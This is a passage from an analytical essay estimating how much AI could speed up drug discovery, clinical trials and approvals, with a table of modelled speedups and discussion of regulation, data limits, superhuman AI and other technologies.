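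Large companies already have more candidates than they can test. One of them told Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, that it had found more good drugs than it could afford to develop. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes trials as the real bottleneck, and Formation Bio is trying to speed them up with AI. Hospitals are also stretched, with more than half of trial sites reporting a shortage of capacity, according to the consultancy Bain.

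Slow trials also lead investors to fund fewer projects. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept early measurements for most blood-cancer drugs, so the trials are shorter and companies have more time to sell the drug before its patent expires. The study estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Saving months before a company files its patent would not have the same effect, so investors have more to gain from faster trials than from a faster search for the molecule.

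### Fewer rounds of failure

Better predictions could save time that the standard calculation doesn't count. The model's figure of 13.5 years is for a drug that succeeds, but a disease may go untreated for decades because one approach after another fails. Suppose researchers can try only one approach at a time, because each depends on the last trial's results, and they learn whether it works at the end of Phase II. Each round then takes 9.5 years, and at the model's pass rate of 34%, they need about three rounds on average. Phase III and approval add four years for the approach that works. For simplicity, the table leaves out failures in other phases.

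| Scenario | Average rounds | Years per round | Years to an approved drug | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.9 | 9.5 | 32 | 1.0 |
| Phase II pass rate doubled | 1.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Pass rate doubled, candidate in 13 months | 1.5 | 6.1 | 13 | 2.5 |
| First approach always works, candidate in 13 months | 1 | 6.1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| First approach always works, no time before trials | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 |

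Perfect prediction could make a cure arrive four times sooner without shortening any trial, well above the 1.7-fold limit for an individual drug. The gain depends on how often drugs fail now. Knowledge Portal, a research website about medicines, describes a study in which 57.7% of drugs passed Phase II, and at that rate the speedup would fall from 4 to 2.6. The gain would also be smaller where companies already test several approaches at once, because a failure still costs them money but delays them less.

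The main objection is that AI can't learn to predict what happens in people without data from people. Transformer points out that AlphaFold learned from a huge, tidy collection of protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. No such collection exists for cancer. A biopsy captures a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives the example of primate lifespans, which researchers can't measure faster by buying more equipment.

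McCarty finds similar gaps in much simpler biology. If a scientist moves a plant gene into *E. coli*, the best-studied bacterium, nobody can predict whether the cell will make a working protein. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. McCarty expects accurate cell simulations eventually, but thinks researchers will first need faster experiments and better measurements.

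Teslo's view that AI must learn from human trials seems too strict, given Hershberg's example of genetic evidence. Researchers can collect DNA and medical records from many people at once, and those born with a weaker version of a protein show roughly what a drug against it would do. These data have already raised success rates without anyone waiting for a trial. But they can't answer every question, because many common diseases involve large numbers of genes, and a lifelong difference in one protein may not have the same effect as a drug started at 60.

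### Shorter trials and different rules

Amodei now puts more weight on regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that without reform "AI will simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept simulations in place of some tests. His suggestions include predicting toxicity to avoid tests on several animal species, choosing doses more accurately, and using synthetic control arms, which replace some placebo patients with records of other patients.

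If half of rentosertib's 320 Phase III patients were due to receive a placebo, and a synthetic control arm built from existing records could replace them all, recruitment would take 13 months instead of 26. The path from target search to approval would shorten from 133 months to 120, which is 1.1 times as fast.

Hershberg imagines much larger changes, with trials that cost a tenth as much, new surrogate endpoints that make many of them five times faster, and a final application that takes three months. He suggests approvals might then rise from about 50 a year to 500. If we make all three trial phases five times faster and add 13 months to find a candidate and a year of safety studies, the whole process takes about 44 months. That is 3.7 times faster, still well short of ten times, although the number of approvals per year might rise tenfold.

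Looser rules might give patients worse drugs. A commenter on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press worried that surrogate endpoints would let companies advertise a benefit that nobody had checked. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends that regulators check models against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models, and keep monitoring drugs after approval. It would still require a randomised trial wherever nothing else could settle the question. These safeguards are sensible, but under them a new simulation can't replace a slow trial until some slow trials have shown that it works.

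Teslo and Amodei both want better endpoints. They differ mainly over early trials. Teslo wants to make these trials easier to start so that researchers learn more from testing in people, while Amodei hopes simulation will make some human testing unnecessary. Governments could follow Teslo's recommendations without any advance in AI. Money, urgency and emergency rules also saved a lot of time in developing Pfizer's COVID-19 pill, with little help from AI. Much of the usual delay is therefore a matter of choice, but few diseases will ever get the same resources or have so many patients available.

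### From today's tools to superhuman AI

The most important objection to extrapolating from the early results is that the AI behind them was very different from the AI in the forecasts. Between 2019 and 2025, drug companies mostly used programs that proposed molecules or predicted their properties. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim applies "once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", in the words of a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and Amodei's applies to systems that outperform Nobel laureates.

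Another of Teslo's readers made this argument at length. An AI smarter than the best researchers might invent faster ways to get data, such as very accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If a drug then left every patient in a trial healthy within months, the reader argued, nobody would insist on 15 more years of study. A third reader doubted that intelligence would be enough, and asked whether the mathematician John von Neumann would have been better at finding drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist. The first replied that von Neumann would have looked for better methods, and that his work on computers helped later scientists find drugs.

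This reply deserves to be taken seriously, because a good scientist can decide that a whole type of experiment is a waste of time, which a program that ranks molecules can't do. Better judgement of this kind might have saved zasocitinib's designers several years. So it is a mistake to treat the 1.3 speedup from today's tools as a forecast for superhuman AI. Angelo (2026) reports in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* that Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said current AI is "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology and chemistry. He may be right, but for the same reason, that doesn't count for much against Amodei.

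Critics answer that some delays would remain however intelligent AI became. Transformer argues that weather forecasters can simulate the atmosphere because they know the equations that govern it, while biologists don't have a full list of what the body contains. The article also says that laboratory biology needs many small decisions based on faint signals, and Kimmel adds that robots still can't match the human hand. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. His laboratory took six months to find the cause. A brilliant AI might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if something in the laboratory could detect the oily residue.

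Missed forecasts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Isomorphic Labs missed its first target date for a human trial despite its fast software, and Insilico's time per candidate has not visibly fallen as AI has improved. Both companies used AI within an otherwise ordinary process, so their experience shows that better design software has limited value by itself, but not what would happen if AI redesigned the process.

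A firmer limit is how long patients must take a drug before anyone can tell whether it works. Rentosertib's successive trials include 15 months of treatment, so a tenfold speedup would leave about one month for everything else, including discovery, safety studies, recruitment and approval. For osteoporosis, where Phase III trials follow people for three to five years, the overall speedup could be at most 2.7- to 4.5-fold, even if all the other work took no time. An AI could get past these limits only by finding an earlier measurement that doctors and regulators trust, or by making a drug that works much faster. Both are possible, but we can't reliably estimate how likely they are from the early results.

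### From medicine to other technologies

Medicine is a poor guide to fields without human trials, because those trials account for so much of its delay. In the model, a molecule that needs the same search and safety studies as a drug, but no human trials, would take 66 months. Finding the candidate in 13 months instead of 54 would reduce the total to 25, a speedup of 2.6. If the molecule needed no safety studies either, the speedup would be 4.2. Software that makes a drug arrive 1.3 times faster could therefore have a much larger effect in those fields.

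But a field without a medical regulator can still be slow. Instant computing would have saved Microsoft and PNNL only three days of their nine-month battery project, and the A-Lab's correction took more than two years with no regulator involved. Nobody has timed the stages of development across many materials as Paul and colleagues did for drugs, so we can't calculate a comparable overall speedup for materials.

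In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up industry too, because they think human labour is the main constraint on its growth. If robots could build factories and more robots, the slow stages of manufacturing might get shorter, whereas a five-year study of bone fractures would still take five years. Transformer, however, predicts that it will take years, if not decades, to build robots that can do delicate laboratory work. Assembling batteries may be easier for robots than handling newborn mice, but drug timelines provide almost no evidence about battery assembly.

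Rules also affect other technologies, sometimes after they have been invented. Amodei says nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but had less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. By contrast, he argues, medicine is unusual because doctors generally do use a drug once it is approved. A new reactor might therefore take longer than a drug to come into wide use, even if it is quicker to design.

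Slow medical progress offers the least reassurance about weapons, because the eight years between a drug's first human trial and its launch would not delay a weapon. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and that it works, while someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to prove safety and can accept much weaker evidence that a weapon works. A government that fears falling behind a rival might also cut short the testing of drones or other military equipment. Weapon developers still have to obtain materials, build things that work and learn practical skills. The biology trial with beginners suggests that AI advice alone didn't overcome the lack of practical skills in 2025.
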